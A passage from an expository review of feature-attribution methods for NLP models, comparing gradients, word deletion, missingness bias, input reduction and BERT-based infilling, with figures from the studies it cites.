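| Deletion and sensitivity analysis | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Deletion and gradient times input | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Deletion and integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Sensitivity analysis and integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

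Harbecke and Alt suggest that the low correlations between infilling and the gradient methods may show the danger of ignoring discreteness. But a low correlation doesn't show which method is wrong, or whether both are, and the correct scores are unknown. We should also expect some agreement between infilling and deletion, because both subtract the output for an altered text from the output for the original. Sensitivity scores are never negative, so they cannot match scores that are positive for words supporting a class and negative for words counting against it.

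The thesis offers a rule of thumb that two methods with unrelated results are unlikely both to be very good. Gradient times input is suspect by this rule, because its results don't correlate with those of any other method, including the other gradient methods. The discreteness of text is probably not the main reason. Integrated gradients agrees with deletion more than the other two gradient methods do on all three tasks, even though it passes through far more unreal inputs. If those inputs were the main problem, it should agree least. A better explanation is that integrated gradients, like deletion, measures the effect of a large change, while the other two use the slope at a single point, which can be almost flat.

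### Gradients in large language models

Gradient methods remain attractive for large models because they need little compute. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes*, running the model took 0.069 seconds on one graphics card, and the backward pass that scored every token took another 0.027 seconds. At that speed, leave-one-out on a 100-token prompt would take about seven seconds with the runs done one after another.

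*Jacobian Scopes* scores a token by how much a tiny change in its embedding could affect some feature of the output. That feature is the raw score of a particular next word in one version, the whole distribution over next words in another, and the model's confidence in a third. In six models with one to four billion parameters, setting the embeddings of the tokens that gradients ranked highest to zero reduced the log-probability of the correct word 3.4 to 7.4 times as much as doing the same to random tokens. These figures use the best gradient method in each case.

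This is good evidence that slopes can predict the effects of large changes. Gradient times input also did well here, so its poor results in RoBERTa do not carry over to every setting. It may have done better here because *Jacobian Scopes* uses raw scores instead of probabilities, which avoids the flat region near certainty, and because its version of the method ignores signs, so positive and negative products within an embedding cannot cancel out.

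But no text can produce a zero vector. When the experimenters used padding tokens instead, the advantage over random tokens shrank to 1.2 to 1.3 times for the smallest Gemma model, but remained about fourfold for the smallest LLaMA. The paper compares its methods only with random choice and other gradient methods, so it does not show whether leave-one-out would have picked more important tokens.

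Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine gradients with removal because a word can matter even where the gradient is zero. In their toy example, a function of two numbers stays at zero until their sum passes 2. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, yet raising the first number to 2.1 changes the output. Integrated gradients also gives zero if the path starts at (−1, −1). This counts less against integrated gradients than it seems to, because a removal method with the same baseline would also give zero, since setting either number back to −1 leaves the output unchanged.

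HETA's score has three parts. The first measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, and can detect some effects that the slope misses. The second measures how much the distribution over next words changes when the token is masked, for example with a zero or average embedding. HETA adds these two with equal weight and multiplies the sum by the third, an estimate of how much information flows through attention from the token to the prediction.

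Pramanik and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, which is the closest they come to comparing gradients with deletion. On GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, curvature alone did slightly better than masking alone on all three measures. For two of these, they measured how the output changed when they altered the input according to the scores. For the third, they joined an irrelevant story to a science passage and checked whether the scores favoured the passage with the answer. On this measure, curvature scored 2.97, masking 2.74 and the full method 4.70.

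In stress tests with Microsoft's Phi-3, the order was reversed. Masking alone matched the annotated answer words better (0.82 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect), but the annotations came from two OpenAI models, so this comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The rankings from masking alone also changed less when a sentence went from active to passive, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.54. Neither approach was consistently better, and these tests used masking rather than deletion.

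## The case against deletion: the remaining text is unnatural

When a word is deleted from a sentence, a classifier may react to the damaged grammar as well as to the missing word. Harbecke and Alt illustrate this with a hypothetical sentiment classifier that labels ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which it labels as negative. Deleting "a" also changes the label to negative, because "It's masterpiece." is ungrammatical too.

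Suppose this classifier gives all ungrammatical text a 0.90 probability of being negative, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for both "It's a masterpiece." and "It's a failure." Deleting any word of the positive review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.10, so "It", "'s", "a" and "masterpiece" all score 0.85. Deleting any word of the negative review lowers the probability of "negative" only from 0.95 to 0.90, so every word scores 0.05, including "failure". The scores depend on the review's label and not on what the words mean.

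Grammar can also determine how words rank in a longer review. Deleting "true" from "It's a true masterpiece." leaves a grammatical sentence, so "true" scores about zero while "a" still scores 0.85. Replacing a word with a placeholder does not help if the classifier also treats "It's a UNK." as ungrammatical.

This classifier is Harbecke and Alt's hypothetical example. When they deleted a single word from the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", their RoBERTa classifier reversed its prediction. A classifier that labelled all broken text as negative could not do this, so theirs does not have the bias in its extreme form. A weaker bias could still raise the scores in positive reviews and lower them in negative ones.

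### Missingness bias

The hypothetical classifier has a severe case of missingness bias, because removal itself shifts its predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term for image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on them. It labelled a partly blacked-out picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. When they blacked out half of every image at random, the predictions for the whole dataset clustered in a few classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". The network was evidently responding to the pattern of black squares.

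The usual measure compares how often a classifier chooses each class on intact and on altered inputs. Let p(c) be the share of intact inputs that it assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of inputs with randomly removed features. Sridhar and colleagues define the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

bias = Σ q(c) × log [ q(c) / p(c) ]

The sum runs over all classes and is zero if the shares do not change. Suppose a classifier labels half of the intact reviews as positive, but only 10% of the altered ones. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37.

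A high value does not prove that removal misled the model. A spam filter should flag fewer messages when the suspicious words are missing, and this would also change the shares. Sridhar and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation for a classifier that detects tumours in brain scans. Even when they avoided hiding the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, the predictions shifted towards "healthy". A low value can hide changes in individual predictions. If half of the reviews predicted to be positive switched to negative and an equal number switched the other way, the measure would be zero.

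Missingness bias can make an explanation little better than a random one. Jain and colleagues ran LIME using each of eight colours to fill the hidden regions of an image. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for one colour overlapped with those for another barely more than randomly chosen regions would. Hiding the top-ranked regions also changed the network's predictions no faster than hiding random ones.

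Jain and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using a vision transformer, which treats an image as a set of tokens, and dropping the tokens for the hidden patches. They remark that words, unlike parts of images, are easy to remove. But deleting a word has two effects that dropping a patch does not. It shifts the position of every later word, whereas the remaining patches keep the codes for their original positions, so attention masking is the closer equivalent in text. It can also make the text ungrammatical.

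### Input reduction

Harbecke and Alt's classifier reacts too strongly to broken text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found the opposite failure in real models, which kept making the same confident predictions even as their inputs turned into nonsense.

Feng and colleagues' procedure, called input reduction, gives each word a leave-one-out score and deletes the lowest-scoring word. It then rescores the remaining words and repeats for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. To save time, they estimated the scores with gradient times input, and they report that this selected the same words for removal as actual deletion. They also used a beam search, which explores several low-scoring deletions at each step, to find the shortest possible text.

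They tested three tasks, each with its own model, and shortened only one part of the input:

- In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. They shortened the question.
- In SNLI, the model has to decide whether a sentence follows from another sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. They shortened the first of these, called the hypothesis.
- In VQA, the model has to answer a question about an image. They shortened the question.

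The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Input reduction shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

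To check whether the shortened texts still made sense, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and gave crowd workers either the original or the shortened version. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. Other workers preferred these shortened questions to ones cut at random to the same length only 53.7% of the time.

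Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer on complete texts, but doesn't teach it to be unsure about fragments. They ruled out overfitting from training too long, because saved copies of the model from earlier in training behaved in much the same way.

These results show that models can make confident predictions on nonsensical inputs, but not how often this happens. Input reduction searches for deletions that leave the prediction unchanged, so it will find inputs where the model fails in this way even if a typical deletion causes no trouble. The prediction may also come from the part of the input left intact. A paragraph about Tesla's spending may have only one phrase that looks like an answer, and a model could select it without using the question.

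In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, two models with extensive pretraining on general text, and found support for this second explanation. In SQuAD, the most common result of the reduction was an empty question, in about 40% of cases. In those cases, the model apparently picks the most answer-like phrase in the paragraph, and it has no broken question to misread.

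Otherwise, pretraining made little difference. Questions averaging 11.5 tokens shrank to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet, and BERT was more confident about the shortened question than the original in 85% of cases. The results were similar on five other question-answering datasets. People had an F1 score of 41.6 on BERT's shortened questions, compared with 26.5 on randomly shortened ones and 91.2 on the originals.

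A model that can decline to answer can behave more sensibly. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) applied input reduction to Pythia, a model that answers questions about images and can reply "unanswerable". With about half the words removed, Pythia gave that reply to 72% of the questions. Feng and colleagues' models could not decline, so some of their confidence may come from having to choose an answer.

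### Teaching a model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to give the model extra training on the shortened texts. The training maximizes

(log-probability of the correct answers on full texts) + λ × (entropy of the predictions on shortened texts)

Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible answer equal probability, so the second term rewards low-confidence predictions on fragments. The number λ sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy on full texts.

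After the extra training, accuracy on full texts hardly changed, and input reduction stopped earlier. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence was 0.52. The table gives the average length of the shortened texts and the crowd workers' scores before and after this training.

| Task | Words left, before → after | People's score on full text | On shortened text, before | On shortened text, after |
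|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, "follows" | 1.50 → 2.20 | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI, "neither" | 1.50 → 2.20 | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | 1.50 → 2.20 | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

The improvement is clear for SQuAD and VQA but small for SNLI, where hypotheses still shrank to about two words on average across all three labels. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length had no such effect, so the improvement seems to depend on training with the particular fragments that fool the model.

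Later work suggests that the remedy has limited effect on kinds of damage not used in training. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to make low-confidence predictions on four kinds of damaged SQuAD input. Training BERT on inputs with the question missing lowered its confidence on those inputs, but barely changed its confidence when only function words such as "the" and "of" were missing. The entropy of its predictions on those texts was 3.7, compared with 3.4 without the extra training and 11.9 after training on that kind of damage. The effect did transfer between some kinds of damage, such as from shuffled words to deleted function words. But leave-one-out and LIME damage texts in different ways, so a model that makes low-confidence predictions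 on one kind of fragment may still be overconfident on another.

The remedy also fails to make models more reliable in general. When Longpre and colleagues used a simplified version of it, the average F1 score fell by 0.2 points on the type of data used in training and by 2.7 points on other datasets. They suspect that the fragments contain useful signals that people cannot see. As evidence, they found that a model trained on one dataset did much better on fragments produced by a model trained on another dataset than on random fragments of the same length. If they are right, the word "did" may contain real information about the expected answer, and the fact that people cannot understand the fragment does not prove that the model is wrong to use it.

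### Recent language models

The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Experiments on recent language models have also removed large parts of the input, but most do not select words by their scores, so they test the same weakness less directly.

The closest match is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which automatically shortens prompts while preserving the content of the model's output. The method removed 65.3% of the characters on average. Models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated the loss of up to 87%, compared with roughly half for models with about 8 billion. However, these prompts contained several worked examples of the same task, so much of the removed text was repetition. It is sensible for a model to ignore a redundant example, but not to answer the question "did".

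Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, deleted random words from the descriptions of 50 programming problems and ran the resulting code on the original tests. After ten rounds of deletion, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed about 85% of the time, close to their results on the full descriptions. The paper reports a total loss of 90% of the prompt, but its stated method, deleting 10% of the remaining tokens per round, would remove only about 65%. The models probably recognized well-known problems from the function names, which stayed in place. Replacing the name with a neutral word lowered the median pass rate to 65%.

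Memory of the test material may also explain the results of Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They used CLadder, a program that generates questions about cause and effect, and removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what from the questions. Formal causal reasoning could no longer answer them, yet the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues think the models learned superficial patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. A simple classifier that uses only surface features of the questions reaches 87% accuracy. So recent models can still answer confidently without the information a question is supposed to require, at least on familiar material.

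However, recent models do not ignore all damage. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models on questions with some kinds of words removed. The mildest level removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words. Accuracy fell, and most of the commercial models wrote longer answers, by an average of 18 tokens for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell much further when only nouns and numbers, or nouns, verbs and numbers, were left. Some of the drop in accuracy must come from lost information, since a missing "per" or "without" can change the solution to a problem. The longer answers suggest that the questions were also harder for the models to interpret.

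Two other findings weaken the claim that broken text is a problem in itself. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that cutting the worked examples in a prompt down to apparent gibberish can improve a model's performance. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) deleted tokens from models' written reasoning, choosing each deletion to keep the answer likely. This procedure resembles input reduction, but it removed connecting language first and tended to keep the calculations, which a person would also consider important. Reasoning text may be a more favourable case than a short question, because calculations are hard to replace with a guess.

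### What people expect a score to mean

A common objection to deletion is that we cannot tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reject this version of the argument. They say there is no ambiguity for one trained model and one edit, because removing the word changed the output. The output might have been different if the shortened text had been familiar to the model, but that would have required different training data, and therefore a different model.

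Their own objection concerns what people take the score to mean. It has three steps:

1. People expect an attribution score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence for or against a decision. The training data and the training method should therefore shape the score.
2. Training does little to determine a model's output on inputs unlike its training data. That output depends more on the random numbers that set the model's initial state, and on its designers' choices, such as the settings that control training.
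3. A deletion score subtracts one of these poorly determined outputs from the output on the original text. So it partly reflects accidents and design choices that nobody expects an explanation to include.

Hase and colleagues call such a score socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information than people expect. The score can accurately describe the model and still mislead readers.

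Their example is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, in which every input is a single word. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with [MASK], the mask token. The altered input is then always the same, and the score of any word is

score(word) = f(word) − f([MASK])

The classifier never saw [MASK] during its sentiment training, so it never learned whether [MASK] is positive or negative. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different random starting points, both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives [MASK] 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the attribution score for "wonderful" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The explanations are very different even though both classifiers learned the same thing about "wonderful".

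The example exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, but it understates the effect on rankings. Every score in the example subtracts the same number, so both copies of the classifier would still rank the words of the dictionary in the same order. In a sentence, each deletion leaves a different fragment, so the accidental part of the score can vary from word to word and change the ranking.

Longpre and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence on how much the random starting point affects a model's reaction to fragments. If the starting point largely determined that reaction, input reduction should leave different words each time someone retrains the model with a new random seed. In their experiments, the shortened questions from models with different seeds had an average overlap of 57%, where 100% would mean identical sets of words, compared with 14% for randomly shortened questions.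 So models trained on the same data react to fragments in fairly similar ways. The overlap between BERT and XLNet was only 30%, which suggests that design and pretraining matter more than chance.

This weakens the part of the argument about random seeds but not the part about design choices. It is also unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the unnatural text, because two models can learn to use different words even in complete sentences, and the comparison does not measure that.

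The first step of the argument is also questionable, because Hase and colleagues suggest what people expect from a score without having surveyed anyone. An engineer who knows that the score comes from deleting a word may expect only a record of what happened. To solve the problem, Hase and colleagues propose including texts with missing words in training, so that the model's reaction to them is learned from data.

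### A truthful report on a flawed model

Defenders of deletion can reply that a strange score may accurately reflect strange behaviour in the model. Feng and colleagues make this argument about a SQuAD question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" In the accompanying paragraph, the Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Without the word "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question is about.

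Yet input reduction removed "Broncos" first. The model predicts the beginning and the end of the answer separately, and removing "Broncos" changed its confidence in the beginning from 0.90 to 0.92 and in the end from 0.89 to 0.88. A leave-one-out score for the word would therefore be close to zero. The score is low because the model would have answered "Stanford University" whether or not the question mentioned the Broncos. Feng and colleagues call such a low score for the most important word "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself".

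The same defence applies to Harbecke and Alt's hypothetical classifier. Its high score for "a" correctly shows that a missing article can make the classifier label a favourable review as negative. Someone who needs the classifier to handle typing errors would want to know that.

Feng and colleagues admit that leave-one-out can miss a failure that appears only after several unimportant words are gone. In another SQuAD example, they removed the least important word at each step and scored the remaining words again. The word "advertisement" had the highest score at the second step and the lowest at the third, after only one more word was removed. The scores for the full question did not show this instability.

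The more serious concession is that a near-zero score for "Broncos" now shows only that the model does not need the word to reach its answer. The model may still have used the word when it was there, by matching "Broncos" in the question with "Broncos" in the paragraph, and then happened to guess the same answer when the word was missing. Deletion cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model guessed both times.

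High scores have the same limitation. In one of Clarke and colleagues' causal questions, removing the token "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero. Leave-one-out would give "hard" nearly the maximum score, but the deletion alone cannot show that the token strongly influenced GPT-5.2's answer to the intact question.

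## Filling the gap with likely words

Infilling tries to avoid broken sentences by replacing the removed word. The two main versions for text classifiers are Kim and colleagues' input marginalization and Harbecke and Alt's OLM, which combines occlusion with a language model.

### Averaging over the candidates

Both methods score a word in four steps:

1. Put BERT's mask token in place of the word. BERT then gives every token in its vocabulary a likelihood of being the missing one.
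2. Put a candidate into the gap and run the classifier on the completed text. Repeat this for other candidates.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to likelier candidates.
4. Subtract this average from the classifier's output on the original text.

The average in step 3 is

average = Σ p(w) × f(text with w in the gap)

where p(w) is BERT's likelihood for the candidate w, given the rest of the text. The candidates include the original word.

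The weights limit the influence of unlikely candidates that change the meaning. In "It's also, clearly, great fun.", replacing the second comma with "not" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001.

Trying all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary at each position would take about 610,000 classifier runs for a 20-token sentence. Kim and colleagues therefore skip every candidate with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescale the remaining likelihoods to add up to one. This left an average of 791 candidates per position, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. A cutoff of 0.001 left only 33 candidates per position and still gave a correlation of 0.993. Keeping the 100 most likely candidates at every position gave a lower correlation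 of 0.982, probably because some positions have many plausible words and others have very few. Even with 33 candidates per position, a 20-token sentence takes about 660 runs, compared with 21 for deletion.

Harbecke and Alt instead draw 100 words at random for each position. More likely words come up more often, so a plain average of the outputs is already weighted correctly. In step 4 they subtract probabilities, while Kim and colleagues subtract log-odds.

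### "Forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending"

Harbecke and Alt list BERT's most frequent replacements for "forced" in this review, which their classifier correctly labelled negative with near certainty.

| Replacement for "forced" | Number of draws | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
| cold | 3 | 1.00 |
| low, old, quiet, yes | 2 each | 1.00 |
| young | 2 | 0.99 |
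| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.07 |
| real | 2 | 0.007 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| beautiful, nice, perfect, sweet, wonderful | 2 each | below 0.001 |

The outputs for these 43 draws average 0.55. If the other 57 draws gave a similar average, the score of "forced" would be about 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

The deletion score for "forced" is low because the rest of the review is enough for the classifier to predict "negative". The infilling score is high because a word of praise could appear in the same place, and the classifier would then predict "positive", even with "thoroughly condescending" still in the review. The infilling score therefore partly measures the effect of adding "warm" or "wonderful", which the reviewer never wrote.

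Some of the replacements are unnatural too. "Familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending" is an odd sentence, and so is a replacement that begins with "yes". Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model sometimes produces ungrammatical text, or grammatical text that makes no sense for the task.

Harbecke and Alt propose a second score, the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the replacements. It measures how much the choice of word matters at that position, regardless of the original word. The highest value in this review was 0.47, close to the maximum standard deviation of 0.5 for a probability.

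### The first results

Kim and colleagues tested their scores on 700 sentences from film reviews. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens one by one with words drawn from BERT, until they had replaced a fifth of the sentence, and recorded the probability of the predicted class. If the scores are good, this probability should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. The area was 0.4972 for input marginalization, 0.5170 for scores based on the unknown token, and 0.5284 for zero erasure, which uses the padding token.

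That is about 6% better than zero erasure, on a test that fills gaps with BERT, as the winning method does. Kim and colleagues also did not compare their method with actual deletion.

In their second result, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with zero erasure, over 500 explanations. A faithful method should give low scores to words that the classifier does not use, but a method that gives low scores to every word would also pass this test.

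Comparing rankings avoids that problem. Across 100 sentences, input marginalization placed 72% of the words tagged as positive among a sentence's ten highest-scoring tokens, and zero erasure placed 64% there. This favours infilling, but the comparison measures plausibility, and ten tokens are about half of a typical sentence in this collection.

The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the candidates. When Kim and colleagues gave BERT extra training on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They welcomed this because neither word expresses an opinion. But an attribution score should describe the classifier, which had not changed. The scores fell because the language model had become better at guessing words.

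### Why predictable words score near zero

The reason is that the average includes the original word. Let q be the likelihood of the original word and m the average output over the other candidates, weighted by their likelihoods. The average over all candidates is then q × f(x) + (1 − q) × m, and the score is

f(x) − [q × f(x) + (1 − q) × m] = (1 − q) × (f(x) − m)

The factor (1 − q) does not depend on the classifier. If BERT is nearly certain of the missing word, the score is close to zero even when putting any other word in its place would reverse the prediction.

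In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) raise this objection with a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.9793, so the word's score, measured in probability, can be at most 0.0207. For "stone", the maximum is 0.024. In another example, a classifier has to recognize that preparing "hot air balloons for takeoff" contradicts preparing "cars for racing". BERT's likelihood is 0.9997 for "hot", 0.9877 for "air" and 0.9628 for "balloons", because each word is easy to predict from the other two. So none of the three can get a substantial score, although together they create the contradiction.

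Log-odds weaken this limit because they magnify small changes near certainty. The table shows the highest possible scores for "stepping", which occur when every other candidate reduces the probability to zero (m = 0).

| Output on the original text | Average over all candidates | Score in probability | Score in log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.881 | 0.019 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.020 | 1.64 |
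| 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.021 | 4.47 |

A score of 1.64 means the odds fall by a factor of about three. Pham and colleagues give 0.19 as an upper limit on the score of a word with a likelihood of 0.81, but that limit applies to scores measured in probability, and they calculated theirs in log-odds. Their claim that predictable words always score near zero is therefore too strong.

The shrinkage is still large. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.99 with "stepping" and 0.50 both when the word is deleted and when any other candidate replaces it. Deletion then scores "stepping" at 6.6 in log-odds, compared with 1.0 for infilling.

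Highly predictable words are common. Pham and colleagues masked single words in three collections of text, and BERT's top prediction was the original word in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the collection. BERT assigned these correct predictions an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. The highest share came from the collection with the longest texts, where BERT had more context.

Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the factor (1 − q), making the score f(x) − m. But when the original word is predictable, the remaining candidates are all unlikely. In the balloon example, the best alternatives to "hot" are "compressed" and "open", with likelihoods of 0.0001 or less. Pham and colleagues point out that using such words would bring back the unnatural text that infilling is supposed to avoid.

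### Testing infilling against deletion

Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with leave-one-out using actual deletion, the baseline that had been missing. They explained BERT classifiers for three tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (about 20 tokens each), the relation between two sentences (24 tokens), and whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct (299 tokens). They used six tests but set aside two when judging the methods, because each of those two favours whichever method removes words the same way the test does.

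To save time, Pham and colleagues used only BERT's ten most likely words for each gap. On film reviews, the shortcut's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with the full method's. That is a noticeable difference, but both versions did about equally well in the researchers' tests of the shortcut.

One test measured how well the highest-scoring words matched the words people had marked as important. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of highest-scoring words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the method found.

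| Texts | Infilling | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.519 | 0.534 |
| Sentence pairs, words marked by at least two people | 0.524 | 0.544 |
| Sentence pairs, words marked by three people | 0.457 | 0.521 |
| Questions about passages | 0.093 | 0.232 |

Deletion agreed with people better than infilling did throughout, but the first two differences are small. As the derivation would suggest, the gap is largest in the longest texts, where words are most predictable. Infilling found only 6% of the marked words there, compared with 29% for deletion. But people had marked whole sentences in these texts, including words such as "the" and "of", so a method that highlights few words will do badly even if it chooses the right ones. Agreement with people also measures how plausible an attribution seems to them rather than how faithful it is to the model.

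Another test checks whether the scores depend on the classifier at all. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers and recalculated the scores. A method whose scores depend on the classifier should give very different results after this change. On film reviews, 71% of deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of infilling scores. The average change in size was 0.46 for deletion and 0.31 for infilling. The pattern was the same for sentence pairs.

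The factor (1 − q) shrinks every score, both before and after the weights change, so it can explain why infilling scores changed less in size. It is always positive, so it cannot explain the difference in signs. Something else that the experiment does not identify must make infilling scores less responsive.

### Infilling when many words are missing

Removing a single word seldom changes a classifier's answer, so there is little for infilling to correct in leave-one-out. There is much more to correct in LIME, whose copies of a text are missing about half their words. Pham and colleagues therefore made a version of LIME that fills every gap with BERT's most likely word, and applied it to the film reviews with 1,000 copies of each text.

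They evaluated it by removing the highest-scoring words from every review, training new classifiers on what was left, and measuring their accuracy. In one version they deleted the words, and in the other they replaced them using BERT. Accuracy was 92.6% on complete reviews, and it should fall a long way if the scores identified useful words.

| Share of words removed | Top words deleted: ordinary LIME | Top words deleted: LIME with infilling | Top words replaced: ordinary LIME | Top words replaced: LIME with infilling |
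|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 70.4% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

Infilling lowered accuracy further in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. This result is hard to interpret because accuracy with ordinary LIME rose when the share of deleted words went from 20% to 30%, which lost information alone cannot cause. Still, infilling had the advantage in both versions of the test, and also when Pham and colleagues used a BERT with extra training on film reviews.

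The same retraining test showed no such advantage for infilling in leave-one-out. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for deletion scores and 76.2% for infilling scores, a small but statistically significant advantage for deletion. The other comparisons showed no significant difference.

LIME with infilling matched human highlights no better than ordinary LIME did, with an F1 score of 0.557 compared with 0.568. So compared with leaving half of a text's words missing, infilling seems to help a method choose words that a classifier can learn from, but not to make the explanation look more convincing.

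Averaging over many candidates, as the original methods do, is much harder with several gaps. Two words with 791 candidates each give more than 600,000 combinations. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024) uses only the most probable words. It also describes a problem with weighting: a combination's likelihood is the product of its words' likelihoods, so when there are many gaps, the combination with the most probable words can dominate the average and determine the score almost entirely.

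### Two different questions

Deletion and infilling disagree partly because deletion measures what the model does without the word, while infilling measures what the word adds to its context. Harbecke and Alt describe their score as the value of the information a word adds for the model.

Suppose a classifier looks for the word "stepping" and ignores everything else. Deleting the word changes the output completely, so its deletion score is high. Its infilling score, measured in probability, is almost zero because the word is easy to guess from "a good ___ stone for director Sprecher". Both scores are correct for what they measure, but only the deletion score shows that the classifier relies on "stepping".

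Infilling can be a problem when someone is looking for faults in a classifier. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on header words such as "Posting". Headers follow a fixed format, so a language model that had learned the format could fill in "Posting" with near certainty. Infilling would then give the word a low score and could hide the fault that LIME exposed.

Infilling is more useful for understanding a choice between words. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a review uses the word "bit" to soften "disappointing". Unlike zero erasure, input marginalization gave "bit" a negative score for the class "negative", because stronger words such as "very" could have appeared in its place.

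A low infilling score can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the word or that the context makes the word easy to predict. The likelihood q distinguishes the two cases and requires no extra computation, since BERT already calculates it. Anyone who reports an infilling score should also report q.

### Replacing words in a language model's prompt

Infilling has a further advantage for models that generate text one token at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models never learn to treat any token as an absence of information, so zero vectors and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs. The paper's own model, however, learns by predicting masked tokens, so the mask token is a natural baseline for it.

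Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, introduced an infilling method for generative models that needs only their output probabilities. It explains why a model predicted a particular next word, in a loop:

1. Give every token in the prompt a random score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa.
3. Measure how far the probability of the next word falls.
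4. If it falls, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower those of the rest. If it rises, do the opposite.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the original next word is still among the model's three likeliest predictions. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The size of each adjustment depends on the change in probability. For example, a fall of 0.4 adds 0.85 to the raw score of each replaced token and subtracts 0.85 from each of the others. Zhao and Shan average three runs because the result of a single run depends on which tokens the loop happened to choose.

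The ReAGent paper compares its method with seven others, including LIME and integrated gradients, on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The tests randomly set token embeddings to zero, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores, and measure how the next-word probabilities change. ReAGent did best in 17 of 18 comparisons of average results.

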